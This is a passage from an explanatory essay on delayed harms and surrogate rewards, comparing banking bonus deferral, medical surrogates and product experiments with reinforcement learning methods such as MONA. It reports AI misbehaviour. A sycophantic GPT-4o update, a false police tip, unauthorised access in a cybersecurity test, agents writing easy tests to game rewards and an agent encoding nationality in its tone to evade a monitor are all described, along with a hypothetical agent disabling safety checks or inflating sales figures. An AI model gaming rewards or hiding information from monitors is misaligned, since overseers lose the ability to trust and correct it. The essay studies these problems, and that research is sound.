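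| Case | What was rewarded or tested | First harm | First recognition | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Several reward signals, including users' ratings; offline and A/B tests | From 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 (3 days) | Users and OpenAI |
| False police tip | Performing example tasks on web pages | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 (72 days) | Anthropic, in a review of transcripts |
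| Unauthorised access in a cybersecurity test | Attacking systems that were meant to be simulated | January 2026 | August 2026 (about 7 months) | Anthropic, after gathering transcripts for METR |
| Long or repeated chatbot use | Mostly single replies and short exchanges | Unknown; the first death described here was in February 2024 | October 2024 in a lawsuit (about 18 months after first use); March 2025 in a controlled trial | Families, then researchers and OpenAI |

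## Can reward be held back until the consequences are known?

If harm tends to appear after the score is final, an obvious remedy is to finalize the score later. Banks have tried this on a large scale. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators in many countries concluded that bonuses had encouraged excessive risk-taking, and they made banks hold back part of each bonus.

Under deferral, a bank awards a bonus now but pays part of it in instalments over the following years. Each instalment "vests" when it becomes the employee's own. If the bank discovers misconduct or a failure of risk management before then, it can reduce or cancel the unpaid instalments, which is known as malus. Clawback means recovering money the employee has already received. Suppose a trader earns a bonus of £100,000 and the bank defers £40,000. If the trades go wrong before any of the £40,000 vests, the bank can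 keep it, but it would have to claw back the other £60,000 from the trader, who may have spent it.

### How long should an employer wait?

*Only time will tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2017) models how long an employer should wait before paying a bonus. An agent, such as a banker, makes one hidden choice, to work carefully or carelessly, and evidence about that choice arrives over time. A later bonus can depend on more evidence, because the employer still has the early records when the later ones come in. But the agent is more impatient than the employer, so a later bonus also has to be larger. If the agent has no attractive offers elsewhere, the employer should keep postponing the bonus as long as the evidence grows at a faster rate than the cost of impatience.

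In a simple case, the only evidence is whether a disaster has happened yet. The employer promises a bonus at time t if there has been none, and makes it just large enough for careful work to be worthwhile. The expected cost of that bonus, as a multiple of what careful work costs the agent, is

cost(t) = e^(Δr × t) / (1 − e^(−δ × t))

Here Δr is the gap between the agent's and the employer's yearly discount rates, and δ is how much carelessness raises the yearly rate of disasters. The numerator measures the loss from waiting, and the denominator measures the evidence, rising from 0 towards 1.

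Suppose carelessness raises the disaster rate from 5 to 25 percent a year, and Δr is 10 percent. A bonus paid after one year costs the employer 6.1 times what careful work costs the agent. The ratio falls to 2.6 at five and a half years, the cheapest date, and rises to 3.1 at ten years. If carelessness only raises the rate from 1 to 3 percent, the cheapest date moves to about nine years and the ratio there is 15, so deferral is most expensive for tail risk, where employers most need it.

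Early results can even favor the wrong choice. In an example from the 2019 version of the paper, a short-sighted choice succeeds half the time in every period, while the choice the employer wants starts badly and improves. With one possible set of numbers, the better choice succeeds 20 percent of the time in the first period, 36 percent in the second, 49 percent in the third and 59 percent in the fourth. Paying for success in the first period therefore rewards the short-sighted choice.

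### Seven years, then four

The UK first required banks to defer bonuses for at least three years. A parliamentary commission then recommended deferring a substantial part of bankers' pay for up to ten years, and in 2016 the minimum rose to seven years for many senior managers. In October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, cut that minimum to four years. The same minimum now applies to other staff whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's risks.

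In the PRA's analysis, reported in *PS21/25* (2025), 70 percent of the bad results of bankers' decisions came to light within four years, but less than half did within three. More than a fifth therefore emerged in the fourth year, which is a good argument against the three-year minimum that one respondent had proposed. About 30 percent took longer than four years, so they emerged after the bank had paid out the entire original bonus.

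These figures come from large firms' filings for 2018 to 2022, and the PRA and FCA's *CP16/24* (2024), the consultation paper behind the decision, calls them "indicative rather than definitive". The true share of slow harms is probably higher, because the filings can only include harms already discovered. Between 2011 and 2017, for example, firms faced fines and compensation claims over payment protection insurance for conduct that was under way at least a decade earlier.

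The PRA considered the late 30 percent to be within its risk tolerance, partly because banks have other ways to respond. They are expected to suspend payments to anyone under investigation, and they can cut a recent bonus to punish an older failure. The consultation paper also pointed to clawback, which remains possible for five to seven years after an award. The regulators also accepted a shorter wait because most other countries have shorter periods and banks had complained that seven years made it hard to recruit senior people from abroad or from technology companies, though neither reason makes harm surface any sooner.

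The 70 percent figure also overstates how much money is still unpaid when the harm appears. Suppose a senior manager receives a bonus of £1 million. Under the new rules, the bank must defer 40 percent of the first £660,000 and 60 percent of the rest, which comes to £468,000. It may release a quarter of that every year, so if a problem emerges after three and a half years, only £117,000 remains unpaid. Under the old rules, the bank would have deferred £600,000 and released it between the third and seventh years. With equal annual instalments, £480,000 would still have been unpaid.

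Banks also have to be willing to use these powers. The PRA and FCA report that in 80 percent of cases where a bank applied malus to some employees, no senior manager lost any pay. A new rule requires banks to consider cutting the pay of the managers responsible as well.

### Did bankers take fewer risks?

Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), who work at the Bank of England, wrote that evidence on how the rules had affected pay and behaviour was still limited after ten years, although some studies had linked them to lower risk at banks. They also studied pay at six large UK banks from 2014 to 2019. The 2016 change lengthened deferral for only some senior staff, so they could compare the two groups. Total pay rose more for those with longer deferral, and banks cut back more on deferring these staff's bonuses beyond the legal minimum. Both results suggest that banks partly offset the rule. However,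 the affected staff were more senior, so their pay might have grown faster anyway.

The regulators cite research by Sakalauskaite and Harris as a sign that longer deferral also moved pay from bonuses into salaries, which malus doesn't apply to. But in their own summary, Sakalauskaite and Harris attribute that shift to a separate rule, the cap on bonuses.

Laboratory experiments can measure risk-taking directly. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) found that participants took more risk when their bonus grew with their gains but did not shrink with their losses, and that malus reduced this effect. According to the researchers' summary of the experiment, the benefit weakened or disappeared when participants had to reach a high target to earn any bonus. In a later experiment with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that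 malus again reduced risk-taking, but much less when the bonus depended on beating other participants. People took less risk if they could receive a bonus only when their team avoided a loss. The sums were small, so the experiments are better evidence about which conditions weaken malus than about how much it changes behaviour in a bank.

Clawbacks can also push people towards an exploit that the clawback doesn't cover. In *Substitution between real and accruals-based earnings management*, Chan, Chen and colleagues studied companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks for pay based on misstated accounts. Such policies reduce misstatements, but some companies under pressure to meet profit targets switched from adjusting their accounts to changing the business itself, for example by postponing useful spending. The clawback did not apply to these changes because the accounts were accurate.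 These companies' profits and share prices rose for a while, but Chan and colleagues found that the trend reversed after three years.

One theoretical objection to mandatory deferral is that regulators set only one part of a banker's contract, while the bank's shareholders set the rest. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, assume that shareholders want too much risk because they expect the government to bail the bank out. If the law makes them pay bonuses later, they can change the size of the bonus or raise the salary to keep encouraging whatever level of care they prefer. Deferral then helps only if it lowers the cost of encouraging careful management relative to that of encouraging careless management. In their model, moderate deferral reliably does this when bankers have good offers elsewhere, but very long deferral always backfires.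 Encouraging great care requires larger bonuses, which are the most expensive to postpone. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore recommend first making shareholders provide more of the bank's funding, so that they care more about losses.

### Hidden risk can outlast the deferral

A more basic problem is that an unskilled manager can imitate a good record for years, as the theorem behind the imaginary fund manager Oz shows. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that postponed bonuses and clawbacks still leave room for such gaming unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies.

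Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, describe a trader called McCoy. Each year he sells options that bring in enough to beat the market by 5 percent but carry a 5 percent risk of wiping out his fund. His bonus is 20 percent of the amount by which he beats the market. If the bank pays him yearly, five good years earn him about 5 percent of the fund. If it pays him once after five years, his gains have compounded to 28 percent and he gets 5.6 percent of the fund. He has a 77 percent chance of getting through the five years without wiping out the fund.

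That comparison covers only the case in which McCoy survives. When the risk of ruin is included, his expected bonus is about 4.3 percent of the fund under both schemes, so the five-year deferral hardly changes what he can expect to earn.

It could take decades to settle the question from the record alone, but someone who can see that McCoy is selling options can ask about the risk on the first day. Investors need to know the strategy as well as the positions, because Lo's second imaginary fund had the same exposure to a crash without ever selling an option.

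### What changes when the agent is a model

A developer can count an outcome at full value even if it arrives after six months, because a model in training doesn't need a larger reward to make up for the delay and can't leave for another employer. The delay is a problem for the developer, who has to decide whether to keep using and improving the model before knowing how its work turned out. The argument about shareholders also applies to developers, since they write the reward. If a regulator made them include late outcomes, they could still give more weight to immediate ratings.

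Malus and clawback lose much of their force in reinforcement learning, because they work partly as threats. A banker may avoid a risk because they know the bank can cancel their bonus. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model only in response to rewards that have already been computed, so a penalty has no direct effect on training until someone applies it. By then the harm has happened and the behaviour may have spread. The developer can restore a copy saved before the model learned the exploit, but that also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

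A delay in scoring can slow the correction of exploits without making examples scarce. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 software changes a day and the developer scores each one after six months. After the first six months, 10,000 scores arrive every day. But if training removes one exploit and the new model finds another, the developer needs six more months to learn about that one. This allows about two rounds of correction a year, compared with 365 if scores arrive within a day. Examples do become scarce when the tasks themselves are long or rare. Real outcomes also require real users, and a developer can't get more of those by adding machines.

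The late scores are also for text that an older model wrote. To train a new model on them, developers can weight each record by the new model's chance of producing the text divided by the old model's chance. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token. If the new model is 1 percent more likely to choose each of 500 tokens, the weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If it is 1 percent less likely, the weight is about 0.007. A few records can then dominate the training. Developers can cap the weights to make training steadier, but then the weighted scores no longer accurately estimate how well the new model would do.

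A developer can measure a risk faster than McCoy's bank could, because a trader has a single record but one model may do the same thing in thousands of places. If a shortcut has a 5 percent chance of failing each year and the agent uses it in 10,000 unconnected programs, about 500 will fail in the first year. The developer can then estimate the risk with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. A single fund would need 10,000 years of records to match that. This only works if the failures are independent. If every program breaks on the same rare event, such as the loss of a service they all use, 10,000 programs provide little more evidence than one.

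Forecasting is the easiest place to train on real outcomes, because developers can ask about past events instead of waiting for new ones, as *Future-as-Label* does. A common way to score such forecasts is

score = −(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true chance is 30 percent, a forecast of 30 percent scores −0.21 on average and a forecast of 95 percent scores −0.63. A model therefore can't gain on average by exaggerating, as the shopping chatbot could when customers rated it before they knew the outcome.

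Past events are useful only if the model's training text doesn't cover them. If that text ended nine months ago, the developer has to choose events from the last nine months, so the questions can't cover a wait longer than that unless the developer uses an older model. Background articles can also reveal the answer if someone updated them after the event.

A forecast usually doesn't change the event it predicts, so any forecast of that event can be scored against the same outcome. Code and advice do change what happens, so a new patch can't be scored on what happened after an old one.

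For actions like these, a developer can give a provisional reward and correct it later. Suppose 10 percent of an agent's changes eventually fail, and 70 percent of those failures appear within a month. A change that has lasted a month still has a 3.2 percent chance (0.03/0.93) of failing, so the developer can deduct that much from its reward and adjust the score once the outcome is known. The deduction is correct on average, but it is the same for every surviving change. Until it breaks, a shortcut that always fails in the third month gets the same reward as sound work, or more if it does slightly better on the first day's tests.

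## Can early measurements stand in for late outcomes?

A developer who can't wait six months for an outcome can use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts it. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. A good surrogate could also distinguish sound code from a shortcut that will break in its third month, whereas a flat deduction for future failures lowers both scores equally.

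A surrogate needs to do more than rise and fall with the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Among people with the same surrogate value, those who received a treatment must have the same chances of the late outcome as those who did not. The treatment then affects the outcome only through the surrogate. If effects simply add up,

late effect = b × (effect on the surrogate) + direct effect

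where b is how much a one-unit change in the surrogate changes the late outcome, and the direct effect is everything the treatment does by other routes. Prentice's criterion requires the direct effect to be zero. If the direct effect is large and harmful, the surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse.

### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats. One of these drugs, flecainide, received US approval in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that early safety data had linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths.

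The researchers first gave patients a drug and used a portable heart monitor to check whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats. They then randomly assigned the patients in whom it did to continue with a drug or take a placebo. The treatment had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate measure in the patients they compared.

After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, according to Journal Watch (1991). That is 8.3 percent against 3.5 percent, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped using both drugs in 1989, then tested a third and ended that trial in 1992 because more patients were dying on it too.

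The drugs suppressed the extra beats but directly made fatal rhythm disturbances more likely, which counting extra beats did not reveal. Doctors treating individual patients would have struggled to notice the harm, because some people die after a heart attack whatever they take. Comparison with a placebo group revealed it within two years. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns against applying the result to people with quite different heart conditions. A surrogate that works for some treatments and patients may likewise fail for others.

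### Combining several early measurements

A single measurement rarely captures every route by which a treatment works. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several. Their method uses two sets of data. One is an experiment that has early measurements but no late outcomes yet. The other is a set of records, often older, that contains both early measurements and late outcomes, but need not show who received the treatment. From these records, researchers calculate

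index = average late outcome among people with the same early measurements and background

They then work out the index for everyone in the experiment and subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's. The difference is the estimated late effect.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The experiment must assign the treatment at random, or effectively at random. The early measurements must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. They must also predict the late outcome equally well in both sets of data. A World Bank blog post illustrates how this last assumption could fail, using the example of predicting the long-term effects of a job-training programme in Guatemala from Mexican records.

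Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment that began in California in the late 1980s. In Riverside, 4,405 welfare recipients were eligible for the programme and 1,040 were not. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to estimate this effect using only Riverside's early data and the records of 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares their estimates with those from simply assuming that the early effect will last.

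| Quarters of early data | Estimate if the early effect lasts | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The simpler approach gave an estimate almost twice the true effect because the programme's early advantage faded.

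But Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already knew the late outcome. An analyst who stopped after one quarter would have concluded that the programme did very little. This method normally provides no way to test Prentice's criterion, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Without the assumption that the criterion holds, the same six quarters of data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

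The index was less accurate when Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, compared its estimates with the actual results of nine long experiments in development economics. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, which they attribute partly to missing surrogates. The index can also miss harms that arise through routes the early measurements don't cover. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes a cause of overestimates. If a company responds to promising early signs by investing more in a customer, anyone working from its records will attribute gains from the later investment to the early signs.

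### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Exam results are a common surrogate for what students will be able to do later. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) tested this surrogate using the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. It examined how each introductory calculus instructor's students did in that course and in the later mathematics, science and engineering courses that build on it.

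Such a comparison is informative at the academy because the registrar assigns students to instructors at random and everyone has to take the later courses. At most universities it would mean little, because strong students might choose demanding instructors and do well later anyway, and students who learned little might give up mathematics and disappear from the later records. All calculus instructors at the academy use the same syllabus and exams, and each marks the same question for every student, so a lenient instructor can't raise only their own students' grades. Carrell and West also found that students' later instructors had no apparent effect on their earlier calculus results. Such an effect would have been a sign that the assignment wasn't random.

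Carrell and West judged instructors by their students' results in the current course and in later ones. On either measure, an instructor one standard deviation above average raised students' results by about 0.05 standard deviations. But instructors who did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other, with a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings. The instructor whose students did worst in later courses ranked seventh for results in the current course and sixth in student ratings.

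The −0.68 probably overstates the conflict. The covariance in Carrell and West's statistical model was not significantly different from zero, and their estimates imply a correlation of only about −0.15. It is safer to conclude that calculus results were a poor guide to which instructors prepared students well for later courses. Comparing types of instructor gives stronger evidence of a conflict. Students of senior professors did worse in calculus than students of lecturers, but better in later courses. Student ratings were higher for instructors who raised current results and lower for those who improved later ones, the same weakness that immediate ratings of a chatbot have.

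All instructors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught mainly what it would cover. Carrell and West offer this only as a possible explanation. If it is right, teaching to the exam was a reward exploit, and the harm appeared in another instructor's course.

There would be too little data to identify the instructors responsible. Each taught about seven classes of 20, or 140 students. By the rule n = 16/d², a comparison of two instructors could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.34 standard deviations, nearly seven times the 0.05 that separates a good instructor from an average one.

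### How users learn to ignore adverts

Online companies have the same problem with adverts. Showing more adverts raises revenue immediately, but users may gradually learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this learning.

Suppose Google shows extra adverts to one group of users for three months. The difference in clicks between this group and a control group reflects both the larger number of adverts and the change in users' habits. To separate these effects, Google then shows both groups the same adverts. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from the change in habits.

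This method produces a result only after the three months end. Google therefore also draws a fresh group of users every day, shows them the extra adverts for that day only, and compares them with the group that has seen extra adverts all along. Both groups see the same adverts on the same day, so the comparison shows how habits are changing during the experiment.

Hohnhold and colleagues found that users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. This willingness depended on the quality of the adverts users had seen. Google can measure that quality early, so it built a model that uses such measurements to predict the long-term effect. Over two years, Google roughly halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages, and it reports that this was good for users and for the business. The model was based on very few data points because each one required a study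 of about three months.

### What longer product tests have found

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from 15 online platforms. Product tests typically last between three days and three months. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap halves each month, a two-week test would show 28 percent of the final effect and a three-month test 88 percent.

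To see later effects, companies maintain holdout groups of users who do not receive a particular change, or any changes, for months or years. *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* uses a group of Facebook users who had seen no adverts for nine years.

The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time. Netflix provides some of the best evidence. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days. The two led to the same conclusion about 95 percent of the time. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the early prediction, 79 percent also showed a significant benefit at 63 days, and none showed significant harm. The early prediction missed 35 percent of the beneficial changes.

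The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds. An analyst who always predicted "no effect" would have been right about 79 percent of the time, because that share of the 63-day results showed no significant effect. Two months is also short compared with the delays in many of the cases described earlier.

Sigerson and colleagues identify changes to content quality as one of the main places to expect reversals. Facebook removed several quality controls from some users' feeds, including one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. Clickbait is a typical reward exploit, so the rarity of reversals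 among all product changes is weak evidence that they are rare among exploits.

Companies also choose which late outcome to measure, usually continued use or revenue. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix used 123 past tests to build a better early metric and has since computed it for 257 tests. But those 123 tests aimed to improve engagement. A person may use a service for years and regret it, and predicting long-term use more accurately would not detect that harm.

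### When a system optimises the surrogate

All this evidence comes from changes people made for ordinary reasons, such as improving recommendations. Using a surrogate as a reward is riskier because training searches for whatever raises it.

Sigerson and colleagues give an example in which past experiments show that users who are active seven days after a change are also likely to be active after 60 days. A team judged on day-seven activity could send everyone a notification that day, and activity would rise. But early activity had predicted later activity because users who liked the product came back, and the notification would bring users back without making them like the product more.

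Checking a surrogate against past changes gives little protection against exploits. Suppose 990 of 1,000 possible changes raise the surrogate by up to 1 percent and the late outcome by half as much. The other ten are exploits that raise the surrogate by 3 percent and lower the late outcome by 1 percent. If analysts check 20 changes chosen at random, they have an 82 percent chance of seeing no exploits, in which case the surrogate will look excellent. A system that tries all 1,000 changes and keeps the one with the highest surrogate score will always choose an exploit.

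Netflix's record of no harmful launches has the same limit. If something has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1.5 percent for 200 tests. The largest platforms run at least 10,000 tests a year, and at that rate, 10,000 tests could include up to 150 harmful launches. A training run can try far more than 10,000 variations.

In SlopCodeBench, asking GPT-5.5 for tidier code reduced structural decay but did not improve its test results, even though tidiness seems a reasonable stand-in for how easy code is to build on.

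Optimising against a surrogate can still work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which customers a company should target, then compared the results with revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index gave almost the same estimate of the effect as actual revenue did. A policy based directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing one. But choosing which customers to target leaves much less room for exploits than writing code or advice does. Sigerson and colleagues also note that the comparison with a policy trained on true long-term outcomes had little statistical power.

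### What checks against real outcomes can repair

Developers can keep measuring the late outcome for a random sample of users or tasks and compare it with the surrogate's prediction. If the predictions have become too optimistic, developers can reduce the surrogate's weight, add a missing measurement or stop using the surrogate. Sigerson and colleagues think validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments. Even a few can show that a surrogate is failing, but finding the right weights for several early measurements takes many more.

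Checking a surrogate against the late outcome takes at least as long as the outcome takes to appear. Suppose the outcome takes six months and the developers start following a new sample every six months. If an exploit appears just after one sample begins, the next sample will start about six months later, and its result will arrive six months after that. Starting a new sample every day cuts the first delay to at most a day, but the result still takes six months, so correcting the surrogate is as slow as correcting a delayed reward.

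A holdout group can also reveal that something is wrong without identifying the cause. If a company makes 50 changes in six months and users in the holdout group end up better off, any one of the changes could be responsible, or several together. The comparison will also miss harms that reach everyone, including the holdout group, such as publishers writing angrier posts to suit a new ranking.

Long experiments are also a biased sample, because teams usually stop a test early if the first results are very good or very bad. This leaves little evidence that the surrogate predicts long-run outcomes when effects are very large, and very large effects are what an optimiser searches for. Developers could therefore run a long test before launching a change that produces an unusually large gain in the surrogate.

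## Should an AI system be trained to care about later effects?

Delayed rewards and surrogates both bring late effects into the score. But if they work, they train an agent to pursue distant results, which has its own dangers. An agent that earns reward only for passing today's tests gains nothing by keeping a safety check that will matter in six months. If its reward were the company's profit over a year, it would have a reason to keep the check, but also a reason to do anything else that raises reported profit. For example, it might offer to prepare the sales figures and start inflating them months later. Its overseers would have to judge a plan of many steps that could each look harmless, and some of those steps could corrupt the records the overseers rely on.

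### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, proposed a way to make an agent careful without giving it a long-term goal. They argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. If it breaks a vase while crossing a room, it can't put flowers in the vase afterwards. Their method therefore adds a bonus for how easily the agent could do other tasks from the state it leaves behind. In simplified form:

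total reward = reward for the current task + β × (average of γ^N over possible future tasks)

N is the number of steps an ideal agent would need to complete the future task, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the weight of the bonus. An impossible task contributes zero. Suppose four future tasks are possible, each ten steps away, and one needs the vase. With γ = 0.99, the average is 0.90 if the vase is intact and 0.68 if it is broken. With β = 10, breaking the vase reduces the agent's bonus by about 2.3 points.

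The bonus also gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards someone who will eat it. No future task can involve the dish once it is eaten, so an agent with the simple bonus takes it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the agent's state with the state that would have resulted had it done nothing. For each future task, N becomes the larger of the step counts from these two states. Because the dish would have been eaten anyway, the agent gets no bonus for saving it.

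The method was tested in small grid worlds. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per episode for each method, including an older one that rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state.

| Bonus | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Boxes stuck, two-box puzzle | Boxes stuck, three-box puzzle |
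|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, without the comparison | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, with the comparison | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The older method fails on the box because both routes make it impossible to return to the start. The exact future-task method ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, and the neural network that replaced it still left about one box stuck per episode.

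The method can also handle some delayed effects. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Some related methods compare each action with what would happen if the agent did nothing from that step on. Once the door is open, they treat the broken vase as the normal outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare with doing nothing from the start of the episode, when the door was shut, so the agent gains by closing it.

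But the bonus would do little to protect the safety check. It is calculated as if an ideal agent will carry out the future tasks, and such an agent could switch the check back on in one step. With γ = 0.99, that extra step lowers the value of each task that needs the check by only 1 percent. Real engineers, though, may not know that the check is off. The method penalises damage that is hard to undo, but many delayed exploits do damage that is hard to notice and easy to undo.

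Later work has used the idea to make robots more efficient. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a planner that considers the expected effort of future tasks along with the effort of the current one. In one example, a planner that considers only the current task moves a block out of the way and into a region needed for the next task. The anticipatory planner takes the block straight to a region where it can stay, which requires slightly more effort at first. Developers of coding agents could take realistic future tasks from a project's history, as the SWE-Maintain benchmark does, and reward an agent when those tasks succeed on the code it leaves.

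### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite approach. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets exploits that need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such exploits because it credits each step with the rewards that follow it, including any that the step made possible by dishonest means. MONA removes that credit:

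1. The agent takes a step, such as writing a set of tests.
2. An overseer, either a person or a model, rates how useful the step seems for the rest of the task without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training adds this approval to any immediate reward and uses only the sum to adjust how the agent chooses that step.
4. The agent takes the next step, and nothing it earns from then on changes the credit for earlier steps.

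Leaving out discounting, the credit for step i of a run with T steps is

ordinary training: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The agent can still carry out a long plan, as long as each step looks worthwhile to the overseer when the agent takes it.

Suppose a coding agent switches off a slow safety check at step 40, which lets it finish the task and earn a higher score at step 200. Ordinary training gives step 40 credit for that score. MONA rewards the step only according to the overseer's judgement of it. The overseer can reject the step if they realise that the check will be needed in six months, but may approve it if they overlook the problem. MONA therefore removes an incentive to take the shortcut but doesn't add a new reason to avoid the harm.

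### What MONA's experiments found

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each training method ten times with the same rewards.

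The score for the tests counted one tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose the agent can write either easy tests or thorough ones, and its program will pass all of the easy tests but only 60 percent of the thorough ones. If both sets are correct, ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the easy tests and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for the thorough ones. MONA credits that step with 0.1 in either case, so the agent has no reason to prefer easy tests.

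The ordinary agent learned to write correct but overly simple tests, and then programs that did not solve the whole problem. It earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on independent tests. However, Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected what it learned.

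The second experiment used invented loan applications. The applicant's cash flow indicated the rewarded decision in 70 percent of cases, and nationality indicated it in all of them. The agent first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The agent then made a decision from the summary alone. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one earned −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, although the monitor hardly ever penalised it.

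The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It wrote favourably about the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. The researchers also accidentally ran a version that rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. The penalty for mentioning nationality therefore can't be the main reason for the concealment.

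The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a four-by-four grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push in two for double the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original study's published data that the ordinary agent used the exploit in 91.5 percent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never used the exploit and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent.

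Farquhar and colleagues designed all three tasks so that an exploit would earn reward, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps each. The results show that the training method can determine whether an agent learns an exploit even when the rewards are identical. They provide little evidence about how well MONA would work in a run with hundreds of steps, or about harm that occurs after a run ends.

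### What short-sightedness costs

If the measured reward is accurate, an agent trained with MONA will usually perform worse than one trained in the ordinary way. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. An overseer would probably have disapproved of its 37th move in the second game, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

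MONA can still produce an agent that outperforms its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly measures how well that expert would do from each resulting position. But the agent can't learn to value a move for reasons the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring would be enough for the systems of early 2025 and advised against using MONA on them. They intend it for much more capable systems.

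The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a perfect solution to the task, which real developers wouldn't have. Heath replaced it with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and mostly ran each setting once. Longer training might improve the agent or bring the exploit back. An agent that usually fails at the task has few opportunities to cheat, so the absence of exploits is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe.

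Some recent work instead trains language-model agents to account for later effects. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents a method that passes credit from later turns back to earlier ones, and reports gains on search and other agent tasks. A developer who adopted MONA would give up this kind of improvement.

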